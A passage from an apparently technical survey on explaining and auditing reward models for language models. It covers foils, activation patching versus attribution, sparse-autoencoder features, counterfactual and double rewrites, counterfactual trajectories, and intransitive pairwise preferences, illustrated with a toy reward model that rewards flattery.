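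Nadaf's software supports three kinds of replacement. The default puts a component's activity from the dispreferred response into the preferred response, which tests whether the component is necessary for the high reward. The reverse tests whether the component's activity from the preferred response is sufficient to raise the dispreferred response's reward. The third replaces the activity with zeros.

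The toy reward model can illustrate these if we build it from four components. A detector outputs 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, but does not itself add to the reward. A correctness component adds 4 if the detector outputs 1. For a long response, a length component adds 2 if the detector outputs 0 and subtracts 1 if it outputs 1. A flattery component adds 2 to a flattering response. Together they produce the same scores as before. The table shows how far the target's reward of 5 falls when one component's activity is replaced (a negative number means the reward rises).

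| Component | Foil A (wrong, short, flattering) | Foil B (correct, short, plain) | Foil C (wrong, long, flattering) | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Length | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Flattery | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The flattery component is necessary for the target's score relative to foil B. It isn't necessary relative to foils A and C because those responses are also flattering, so the replacement changes nothing. The component works the same way in all three cases, so auditors should name the foil when they report that a component is "necessary".

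The table also shows why attribution and patching can disagree. No component comes after the last three, so the effect of patching each one equals its contribution to the margin. The detector contributes nothing to any margin, but patching it changes the reward because two later components use its output.

The effect of a patch also depends on its direction. Putting foil A's detector output into the target lowers the target's reward by 1 point, while putting the target's detector output into foil A raises foil A's reward by 4. The Shapley value of correctness for this pair is the average of these two marginal contributions.

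Replacing activity with zeros still compares the target with a reference, even though it uses no foil. In the toy model, this reveals the reward for flattery every time, but the result depends on the coding, as with the all-zero baseline for Shapley values. If the detector output 0 for correct responses, setting it to zero would leave the target's reward at 5. In a real network, a component's activity may also rarely or never be zero. Nadaf suggests using zeros when no pair is available and includes a check that flags patched activity far from the normal range.

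Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, show how much the replacement value can matter. They trained small reward models on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences and disabled the 10% of neurons (individual units within the MLPs) that were most active on average. One model trained on both objectives chose the preferred response 51% of the time when they set those neurons to zero, and 7% of the time when they set them to their average values. They used zeros in their main experiments because the results were more stable, which is a sensible practical reason but doesn't show that zero is the right comparison.

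### Where attribution and patching disagree

Nadaf patched all 64 attention and MLP components for one pair from each of three categories, then used the Spearman rank correlation to compare the components' ranking by size of attribution with their ranking by size of patching effect. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
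|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, attribution and patching ranked components at opposite ends of the network highest. The largest attributions went to the MLPs in the last three layers, 31, 30 and 29 (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points). The largest patching effects came from the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the attention component in layer 0 (6.09 points). Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. The Nadaf software's documentation accordingly warns that attribution does not reliably predict causal importance.

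Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. Other paths through the network can compensate for a change to a late MLP, but later layers cannot repair damage to an early one. The detector in the toy model shows that early components can affect the reward without adding to it directly.

Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last MLP, however, because no later component could compensate. Replacing this MLP's activity at the target's last token with its activity at the foil's last token should change the reward by about the MLP's contribution to the margin, apart from the final rescaling. A likelier explanation is how the software handles responses of different lengths. It copies activity position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the target's last token keeps its original activity. The reward head reads only that token, so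 patching the last MLP would have no effect. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the responses.

Copying by position may also inflate the effects of early layers. The words of the two responses don't correspond, so patching an early MLP combines the target's words with the processing of unrelated ones. The largest effect was 30.31 points, while Skywork's average margin on helpfulness pairs was 6.4. Replacing every component with its activity on the foil would change the reward by exactly the margin, so unless this pair had an unusually large margin, the patch probably produced a hidden state unlike that of either response.

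The experiment also used only one pair per category, as Nadaf acknowledges, so it cannot show whether a result is due to the model or to the particular pair. On Skywork's correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention components in layers 11, 9 and 14 instead of the first layers. This may reflect how Skywork judges correctness or a peculiarity of those two responses. Three of the six correlations are statistically significant, but the sample in these tests is the 64 components, so significance does not indicate whether the correlations would hold for other pairs.

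Running time is one obstacle to a larger experiment. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, while patching every component takes about 30 minutes. Still, patching one target against 20 foils would take only about 10 hours on the same hardware. An auditor could then report, for each component, how often replacing it lowered the reward and how much the effect varied across foils. Repeating this for several targets would show how much of the variation comes from the components, the targets and the foils. If attribution and patching still disagreed for nearly every foil, including foils of the same length as the target, the disagreement would be good evidence about the model.

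Such an experiment would have to patch each foil separately, because inserting the foils' average activity can give a different result from averaging the effects of the separate patches. In the toy model, the average detector output for foils A and B is 0.5, which no response produces. Averaging is easier for attribution, because a component's average contribution to the margin is its contribution to the target's reward minus its average contribution to the foils' rewards.

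### Features that both responses share

Components are hard to interpret, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden state into features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features out of a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept, such as refusing a harmful request.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used one with 16,384 features to study reward models trained on about 102,000 safety preferences. To find the features relevant to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected responses (h⁻), and computed

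s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. They then had the language model GPT-4o rate the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and kept the 32 with the highest rating.

These features pick out the data from which a reward model learns about safety. Shi and colleagues ranked the training pairs by the difference in these features, flipped the labels of the top 5% and trained a new model. In the smaller of two models, accuracy on safety tests fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on general chat rose slightly. When they flipped a random 5% instead, safety accuracy was 92.8%.

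But the score cannot detect a feature that is equally active in both responses. Suppose the dataset pairs the toy model's target with foil A and with foil C. Flattery is present in the target and both foils, so h⁺ = h⁻ = 2 and s = 0, even though flattery adds two points to each response's reward. Correctness scores 0.4 and length 0.17. Adding the pair with foil B raises flattery's score to 0.11. Length has a positive score in both datasets although it lowers the target's reward, because s measures where a feature is active, not its effect on the reward.

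Comparing totals can also miss a feature that is more active in the chosen response in some pairs and in the rejected response in others, since the two totals may be equal. Shi and colleagues see the small weight on shared features as an advantage, because it filters out features that are active in both harmful and harmless contexts. That is reasonable for finding what distinguishes the responses in a particular dataset. But an audit could then miss a preference for flattery, which matters because the policy may later produce both flattering and plain answers to the same prompt, and the reward model will favor the flattering ones.

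The label on the highest-ranked feature may be misleading. The feature's score of 0.59 means that it is more active in chosen responses, yet GPT-4o labeled it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. It may respond to refusals that mention the harm they are refusing to help with, but the score and label are not enough to confirm this.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model. Their model, SARM, calculates the reward as the sum of each feature's activity times a learned weight, r = Σ zᵢwᵢ. The features' contributions therefore add up exactly to a single response's reward without a foil, and a feature present in two responses appears in both lists of contributions.

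This solves part of the problem, because an auditor can see that SARM adds points for a feature even when the foil has it too. But preference training adjusts a feature's weight in proportion to the difference in its activity between the chosen and rejected responses. If its activity is equal in both responses of every training pair, the preference loss never changes the weight, and the feature's contribution is not evidence of what raters prefer. For example, one SARM feature with a positive weight is active in calculations and programming. If all responses to a mathematics question activate it equally, it raises all their scores without changing their ranking.

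Zhang and colleagues returned to contrasts to change the model's behavior. They chose a safety feature by comparing its activity on chosen and rejected responses, then multiplied its weight by a constant. This widened the margins on safety pairs, as intended, because it raised the rewards of chosen responses to safety prompts and hardly changed those of other responses, including rejected responses to the same prompts.

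Contrasts can also pick up more than their labels suggest. Nadaf used contrasting pairs to find directions in the hidden state for six concepts, including confidence and hedging. Although confidence and hedging are near opposites, adding either direction to Skywork's hidden state raised the reward by about the same amount (0.77 and 0.71 points per unit). The pairs probably differed in something else that the model rewards. Adding the "agreement" direction raised the reward more than any other, but Skywork scored flattering agreement well below honest correction in Nadaf's text comparisons. The direction may represent something other than flattery, though there were only two such comparisons and they may be unrepresentative.

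Contrast-based methods may be using a small part of the network's activity. Tanwar and Atanasova measured how much each neuron's activity differed between chosen and rejected responses. Across six small language models, each trained for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, the root mean square difference over neurons was between 0.001 and 0.005. They concluded that mostly the same neurons process both responses.

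The whole margin comes from the differences in neuron activity, so they can be important even when their average is small. They may also be concentrated in a few neurons. If 9,999 neurons behaved identically and one differed by 0.3, the root mean square difference would be only 0.003. Judging whether 0.003 is small also requires knowing how large the neurons' activity usually is.

Tanwar and Atanasova selected neurons by average activity instead, which includes neurons that are active in both responses. Setting the top 10% to zero lowered the harmlessness model's accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 percentage points, and the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7. Selecting by average activity found more influential neurons than selecting those whose activity had changed most from the original language model. They didn't compare it with selecting by chosen-rejected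 differences, and setting a highly active neuron to zero is a large disturbance in itself. Even so, the result suggests that shared activity matters to a reward model's judgments.

They also used patching to compare models instead of responses. About half of the neurons selected in the helpfulness and harmlessness models were the same. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained on both objectives tended to shift its accuracy on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions, depending on which model the activity came from. All three models read the same text, so there is no need to match positions across different responses. But the foil is now another model's activity. The result therefore helps explain why two reward models judge a response differently, but it does not explain why either model prefers that response to another.

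## Rewritten responses as foils

Two responses by different writers differ in so many ways that neither attribution nor patching can easily tie their margin to one difference. An auditor can instead make a foil by changing one thing about the target, then score the result. Lipton argued that a foil often stands in for an altered version of the target anyway, and a language model can now write that version in seconds. It is harder to decide what counts as one change and to make it without making others.

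### The nearest input with a different result

The idea comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan application that failed with an income of £30,000 and would have succeeded with £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of what score the model would have returned if some variables had different values and all the others stayed the same. Ideally, the changes are as small as possible.

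To find such an explanation for a model f and an input x, they choose a desired output y* and search for the input x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y*)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes outputs far from y*, and the second penalizes inputs far from x. The parameter λ is raised until the output is close enough to y*.

The explanation can change with the definition of the distance d used in the search. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39 had a prediction slightly above average. When they measured distance in raw numbers, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they rescaled each variable by its spread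 in the data, it had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. For the same student and model, the explanation shifted from mostly grades to mostly the exam score. For another student, the raw distances led to an impossible grade average of −1.6.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that rescaling features by the training data does not settle how to compare changes in them. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's might make it $10,000. They would rather measure how hard a change would be for the applicant, but that varies from person to person. Changes to a text are also hard to compare. Inserting "not" can reverse an answer, while cutting fifty words of padding may change nothing of substance.

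They also doubt that everything else can stay the same. An applicant who raises their income by changing jobs resets their length of employment to zero, and may be rejected again. One who waits for a raise improves on both measures, and may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. Similarly, adding a worked derivation to a response makes it longer, and adding an apology changes its tone.

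A counterfactual also has a reference point, the boundary at which the decision changes. Barocas and colleagues contrast this with the official commentary on US credit rules, which suggests that lenders find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the average applicant, or with the average of those who only just passed. The easiest change may not involve the most damaging feature, so an explanation that mentions only the easiest change could hide that a decision depended heavily on race. Wachter and colleagues likewise warn that a feature left unchanged in a counterfactual was not necessarily irrelevant. They recommend giving several counterfactuals, but somebody then has to choose among them, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* adds to the difficulty.

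This 2026 paper shows that one of the two basic forms of counterfactual always exists, but that there can be very many counterfactuals when features have many possible values.

### When a rewrite counts as a counterfactual

Jiang and colleagues adapted the method to reward models by treating each comparison of two responses as a decision. Let y₊ be the response with the higher reward and y₋ the one with the lower reward. They classify a rewrite of y₊, written y₊′, as follows:

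- counterfactual if r(y₊′) < r(y₋), so that the preference reverses
- semifactual if r(y₊′) ≥ r(y₋), so that it does not

The test for a rewrite of the losing response is whether its reward rises above r(y₊). Whichever response is rewritten, the threshold is the reward of the other original response, so the original foil still matters even though the rewrite is a new foil.

The toy reward model gives the target response, which is correct, long and flattering, a score of 5. The table shows the result of changing one feature at a time.

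| Rewrite of the target | Reward | Change | Against foil A (scores 2) | Against foil B (scores 4) | Against foil C (scores 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made wrong | 4 | −1 | Semifactual | Semifactual (tie) | Semifactual (tie) |
| Made short | 6 | +1 | Semifactual | Semifactual | Semifactual |
| Made plain | 3 | −2 | Semifactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |

Removing the flattery always lowers the target's score by two points, but this reverses the preference only against foils B and C. The target leads foil A by three points, and no single change eliminates that lead. An auditor who looked only at the labels would conclude that flattery mattered in two comparisons and that nothing mattered in the third.

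The result for foil C is odder, because the method picks out flattery, which foil C shares with the target, and misses correctness, the only difference between them. On Lipton's account, flattery cannot explain why the target won, since both responses have it. The method picks it out because making the target plain reverses the preference. Making the target wrong turns it into foil C and produces a tie, which counts as a semifactual.

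This is because the rewrite shows what the target needs to keep in order to win, whereas Lipton's condition concerns what the target has and the foil lacks. The rewrite may be more useful to an auditor worried about flattery, since a direct comparison with foil A or foil C hides the reward for flattery. But it would be wrong to report that the target beat foil C because it was more flattering.

The semifactual label also covers opposite effects, a limitation Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Making the target wrong lowers its reward and making it short raises it, but both count as semifactuals. Reporting the change in reward next to the label removes this ambiguity, and the change doesn't depend on the original foil.

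### Fifteen rewrites of each response

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce the rewrites in two steps. They first gave it the prompt, both responses and their rewards, and had it list the words in one response that were relevant to each of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, clarity, assertiveness and verbosity. GPT-4o then rewrote that response once for each attribute, concentrating on the listed words, to make a winning response worse on that attribute or a losing response better. The instructions also asked for the rewrite of a winning response to be worse than the other response, and the rewrite of a losing response to be better, so the original foil could influence the wording of the rewrite as well as its label.

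Tests of the method used three small reward models (0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters) and 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. The table shows how often each method found at least one counterfactual for both the winning and the losing response. Polyjuice is an older rewriting program based on GPT-2.

| Dataset | Attribute rewrites | Random rewrites by GPT-4o | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69% | 22% | 26% |
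| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 80% | 21% | 13% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% | – |

Nearly all of the advantage of attribute rewrites over random rewrites comes from the losing responses. On the helpfulness data, random rewrites made the winner lose in 84% of comparisons, slightly more often than attribute rewrites did (81%), but they made the loser win in only 23%, compared with 98% for attribute rewrites. A good answer is easy to make worse, so when a winner loses after a rewrite meant to reduce its clarity, the cause may be reduced clarity or general damage. Counterfactuals for losing responses are therefore usually better evidence about the named attribute.

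The results also depend on how much the rewriter changes. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the instruction to concentrate on the listed words, the share of helpfulness comparisons with a semifactual for both responses fell from 74% to 13%. In most comparisons, then, every rewrite of at least one response reversed the preference. This is the distance problem again, and it would make all 15 attributes look decisive. Even with the instruction, the changes were substantial. The word-level edit distance, presumably as a share of the text's length, averaged about 0.6 on the two HH-RLHF datasets, where responses are often a sentence or two, and 0.31 on HelpSteer2, where they run to about 800 words.

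To summarize which attributes each model responds to, Jiang and colleagues took 500 comparisons per dataset, kept those where all three models agreed, and counted how often the rewrite for each attribute reversed the preference. One model's training data included the harmlessness dataset. On that dataset, it was most sensitive to harmlessness, private information, neutrality and whether the response avoided answering, and its attribute ranking differed from the other two models' rankings. This is encouraging because the method detected a difference the researchers already knew about.

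The rankings of attributes for winners and losers had little in common, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.49, so the attributes that make a good response lose are often different from those that would make a bad one win. These rates are also hard to compare between models, because a model with narrow margins will change its preference more often whatever the attribute. On HelpSteer2, when GPT-4o improved the losing response, one model reversed its preferences much more often than the others for every attribute. Narrow margins or greater sensitivity could explain this equally well.

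Rewrites are especially useful for distinguishing models that agree on the original pair. In one example, two reward models preferred a response that withheld somebody's private phone number over one that tried to help find the number's owner. Rewrites that made the preferred response less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive reversed the first model's preference but not the second's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had better grounds for its choice.

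The clearest finding came from comparing original responses directly with their rewrites. Several rewrites had inserted "the hell" into polite questions such as "What do you mean?", and some rewards had gone up. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such cases. The three small models preferred the ruder version to the original 51% to 75% of the time, while two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so 30% and 15% of the time. The two texts differ by two words, and because the original is the only foil, the result doesn't depend on a threshold set by a third response.

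GPT-4o had no access to the reward model while writing, so it could not aim for a reversal. Jiang and colleagues would like a closer link between the rewriting model and the reward model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) makes a related objection, that counterfactuals of this kind mix appropriate responses with inappropriate ones. It uses the reward model to guide the search toward appropriate responses that the model scores wrongly. That should find more flaws per rewrite, but a search for failures can't show how common they are. An auditor who wants to estimate the failure rate still needs rewrites chosen without regard to the score.

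### Side effects and the second rewrite

A rewriter may also change things it wasn't asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o rewrote a film review so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the typos. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Taken at face value, this would mean that the reward model scores reviews lower for opening with a vowel.

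They address this by having GPT-4o rewrite the first rewrite to restore the opening vowel. The reward stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite contains typos, so comparing them isolates the vowel, which has no effect.

Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. If the original response has the attribute, the estimate of its effect is

δ = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)),

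and if the original lacks it,

δ = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average of δ over a dataset estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in reward when a response is given the attribute and nothing else changes. The formula does not use the original response's score. The rewriter now produces both the target and the foil.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, and approaches the true effect as the dataset grows, under two conditions. First, the side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute. Second, the reward must be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and whatever rewriting never alters, and one that depends on whatever else rewriting may alter. The second part then has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it cancels on average when one score is subtracted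 from the other.

The toy model shows why the second condition matters. Suppose an auditor wants to measure the effect of correctness on the score of a correct, short, plain response. The response scores 4 and would score 0 if it were wrong but otherwise unchanged, so the true effect is 4. The table compares a rewriter that always adds flattery with one that always makes the text long.

| | Rewriter adds flattery | Rewriter adds length |
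|---|---|---|
| Original: correct, short, plain | 4 | 4 |
| First rewrite: made wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Second rewrite: made correct again | 6 | 3 |
| Estimate from one rewrite | 2 | 2 |
| Estimate from two rewrites | 4 | 1 |
| True effect | 4 | 4 |

Flattery adds two points to any response, so it cancels and the second rewrite corrects the error. Length doesn't cancel, because its effect depends on whether the response is correct. In this case, the double rewrite measures the effect of correctness in long responses, which is one point, and does worse than the single rewrite. Language models tend to expand and tidy what they rewrite, so an auditor has reason to check for this interaction.

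Some samples in *RATE* suggest that the first condition can fail too. One response introduced a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. When GPT-4o made the sentiment negative, it changed this to "unable to", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o made the sentiment positive again, the reward rose to 0.109. The first rewrite seems to have made the response false as well as negative, and the second undid both changes, so the difference of 0.07 probably includes some reward for accuracy. In another sample, the attribute made no sense for the text. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes had become one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases and avoided datasets where they were common.

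The double-rewrite method does well where the true effect is known. Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of the opening vowel in three ways. As they added more typos, the simple difference in average reward between the two groups and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive and estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should hardly respond to length. The simple difference changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

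On real reward models, the simple difference gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias others have reported may be mainly an artifact of comparing responses that differ in other ways. This would not explain the results of Fein and colleagues' padding experiments, which changed only the padding. The two studies also manipulated different things, since GPT-4o probably adds content when it lengthens an answer. Reber and colleagues note that the instruction to the rewriter defines the attribute.

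An average effect also depends on the dataset. In the toy model, length has opposite effects on right and wrong answers, and these average to zero if two thirds of the answers are correct. Reber and colleagues therefore report separate averages for responses that originally had the attribute and those that did not, and these can differ considerably. Because both averages cover many pairs, they describe the reward model's general behavior and may not fit the particular response an auditor is asking about.

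### Adding a behavior and taking it away

He et al. use rewrites to test explanations of individual pairs. Their explainer describes behaviors in free text, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it", instead of choosing from a fixed list. A separate language model then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes the first test if adding the behavior raises the reward, and the second if removing it lowers the reward. Unlike in Jiang et al.'s method, the preference need not reverse, so the rewrite's reward doesn't have to cross the other response's reward.

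The original pair still determines which behaviors get tested. Before any rewriting, a language model searches each response for short phrases that show a given behavior, and He and colleagues discard explanations that fit both responses equally well. In the toy model, this would rule out flattery as an explanation of why the target beat foil A.

They also use the test results for training. The explainer first learned from about 4,800 sets of explanations by GPT-4o. It then proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs. A second round of training made it more likely to produce the explanations that had passed both tests and less likely to produce the others. The table shows the results for one reward model, FsfairX, on 300 new pairs with three explanations each.

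| Source of the explanations | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardExplainer (best version) | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |

After only the first round of training, the same explainer passed both tests 32.33% of the time, so the feedback made a large difference. On two other reward models, the best versions reached 41% and 45%, compared with 35% and 38% for GPT-4o.

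The last row is an unfair measure of the earlier method. Jiang and colleagues try all 15 attributes and report which ones reverse the preference. For this comparison, GPT-4o instead picked three attributes per pair in advance, so the figure measures how well GPT-4o can guess from a list of broad labels.

About half of the best explainer's explanations still failed at least one test. Probably only some of these failures occurred because the behavior doesn't affect the reward. An edit with no systematic effect would lower the reward about half the time, and clumsy editing should lower it more often, but removing an attribute lowered it in only 28% of cases. Many explanations probably failed because the behavior didn't distinguish the two responses, or because the rewriter used its option to decline the edit.

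A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that only some explanations received both rewrites and that, for those, the results of the two tests were independent. The share with both rewrites would then be the product of the two separate pass rates divided by the rate for passing both, which is 79% for RewardExplainer, 56% for GPT-4o and 37% for the attributes. In all three cases, about 60% of the explanations with both rewrites would have passed both tests. If that is right, training mostly taught the explainer to name real differences between the responses, and taught it less about which differences affect the reward model's judgments. Independence is a strong assumption, however, so this is a hypothesis that could be checked against the individual test results.

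A true explanation may fail a test. In the toy model, adding length to foil A raises its reward, but removing length from the target also raises the target's reward. Length passes one test and fails the other because it interacts with correctness, which passes both. These two effects of length are the marginal contributions behind its Shapley value of +0.5. An auditor who discarded every explanation that failed a test would miss such interactions.

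A pass is also ambiguous, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. In one example, a user asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the reward model preferred a worked answer of 24 to a bare answer of 4. (The solution is −1, so both are wrong.) Removing the step-by-step explanation lowered the reward by 3.59 points, more than the 2.42-point margin between the two answers. Removing the restatement of the equation lowered it by 0.47. Both passed as explanations of the preference, though only the first change was large enough to reverse it. Unlike Shapley values, these effects need not add up to the margin, because the behaviors overlap.

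Rewriting a response to change one behavior can also change others. Making an explanation step-by-step, for example, also makes it longer. He and colleagues told the rewriter to preserve length and unrelated content, and two language models gave its edits average scores above 9 out of 10 on a sample of 50 pairs. But the explainer learned from the outcomes of rewriting, so it could have learned to propose behaviors whose rewrites reliably introduce some other rewarded change. Using a different model to rewrite during evaluation helps only if the two rewriters tend to make different unintended changes. Repeating the evaluation with a second rewrite, as in *RATE*, would be a better check.

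Some independent evidence suggests that the explanations are useful. He et al. had the explainer identify superficial behaviors that a reward model favored, added these behaviors to rejected responses and retrained the model to keep rejecting the altered responses. On a benchmark of tricks that exploit reward models, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. For the strongest of the three models, the gain over ordinary data was only 0.4 percentage points.

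### Counterfactual trajectories

Counterfactuals can also explain learned rewards outside language. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) studied a simulated burning building in which an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They took part of a trajectory, returned to its starting state and searched for a different sequence of actions. The explanation shows both sequences with their average rewards. Because the simulator carries out every action, the counterfactual is always something that could have happened, which is not guaranteed for a rewritten text.

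Wehner and colleagues combined six criteria to define a good counterfactual. These included a large difference in reward, closeness to the original, and realism, which they measured by whether the counterfactual earned a high reward, as a trained agent's behavior would. To measure how informative the explanations were, they trained a neural network on 800 of them and tested how well it predicted the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most. Explanations from the best search were much more informative than random ones, and a large difference in reward was the criterion most closely associated with informativeness. Of 30 weightings of the criteria, the one that produced the most informative explanations gave closeness a very high weight and realism a low one. They tested only a neural network in a single environment, though, and people may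 need different explanations.

### Minimal rewrites and natural foils

A rewrite isolates a difference better than a natural foil does, but it is less likely to be a response that anyone would have given. Wachter and colleagues pointed out this problem in image recognition, where a barely visible change to a picture can alter its classification. The altered picture is very close to the original but unlike any real photograph, and they concluded that it is as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as from a nearby one. Similarly, a reward model's score for an odd rewrite is weak evidence about how it scores ordinary responses. Natural foils avoid this problem, particularly if they come from the model whose responses the reward model will judge.

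Natural foils also show which differences come up in practice. The preference for "the hell" is a real flaw, but it will seldom decide between two samples from a polite chatbot, since neither is likely to contain the phrase. Which responses win depends on both how much a feature changes the reward and how often real alternatives differ in that feature, and a rewrite measures only the first.

The better foil depends on the question. If the auditor wants to know whether a reward model rewards flattery, the foil should be a rewrite that removes only the flattery, because a natural foil would differ in other ways too. Averaging over many natural foils does not separate features that occur together in the data, as the typo experiment showed. If the auditor wants to know why the model scored one particular answer above another, the other answer has to be the foil. Rewrites can then help identify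 which differences between the two contributed to the margin, provided that the auditor adds each difference to one response as well as removing it from the other.

An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can use natural pairs to find candidate behaviors, as He and colleagues do. This finds behaviors that no fixed list would include, such as adding a precise confidence range to make an answer more credible. But it can't find a behavior that both responses share, so if every response in the pool flatters the user, no pair will reveal flattery. Jiang and colleagues use 15 cruder attributes, but their method rewrites a response along each one, whether or not the foil differs in it. If the list included flattery, their method would reveal the two points that the toy model gives for it, even if foil A were the only other response available.

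## Preferences that depend on the alternative

So far, each response has had its own score, and the foil has mattered only because the auditor subtracts its score from the target's. Some systems instead judge two responses together, so their judgment of one can depend on the other.

A pairwise reward model takes the prompt and both responses as one text and outputs the log odds that a person would prefer the first response. A general-purpose language model can do a similar job if a developer asks it which of two answers is better. Developers use such judges to rank models and to label pairs for training reward models.

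### When no single score fits

For a fixed prompt, let g(a, b) be the log odds of preferring response a to response b, so that P(a preferred to b) = σ(g(a, b)). The probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1, which requires

g(a, b) = −g(b, a).

Functions with this property are called skew-symmetric. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case g(a, b) = r(a) − r(b).

Suppose a judge compares responses on three criteria and sides with the one that wins on more of them.

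| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and warmth, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and warmth. A single score r would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Preferences that form such a cycle are intransitive.

A more general test is to add the log odds around the triangle. If g is a difference of scores, each score is added once and subtracted once, so g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A) = 0. If the judge's log odds equal the number of criteria won minus the number lost, the sum is 3. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse for any connected set of comparisons: if the sum around every cycle is zero, a set of scores exists and is unique up to a constant. Preferences can fail the test without forming a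 cycle. If the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 5 for A over C, the judge ranks A first, B second and C third, but no set of scores produces all three numbers.

Xing looked for this in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis covered 15,001 votes on 32 models, after excluding ties and rarely compared pairs. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the total squared size of the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where scores existed and the only deviation came from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The excess is real but small, and it was weaker when ties counted as half a win. The votes also combine many people and prompts, so they don't show that any individual's preferences are intransitive.

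Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built a reward model that can represent cycles. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of one. With two numbers per response, the log odds are

g(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the second number is 1 for every response, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If the pairs of numbers for A, B and C are arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 70%. On a test of cyclic preferences, the model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) develops the idea by separating preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

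In this model, the foil's numbers act as the weights on the target's. An ordinary reward head multiplies the target's hidden state by fixed weights, and the foil only supplies a number to subtract. Here, a component that raises a₁ therefore helps the target when b₂ is positive and hurts it when b₂ is negative.

Pairwise reward models that read both responses as one text have a further problem, which is that their output depends on the order. In most language models each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the network processes the second response with the first in view but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces the asymmetry but leaves a good deal of it. Let h(a, b) be the raw log odds for the first response, a. An auditor can separate the preference from the order effect by running both orders:

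preference = [h(a, b) − h(b, a)] / 2, order effect = [h(a, b) + h(b, a)] / 2.

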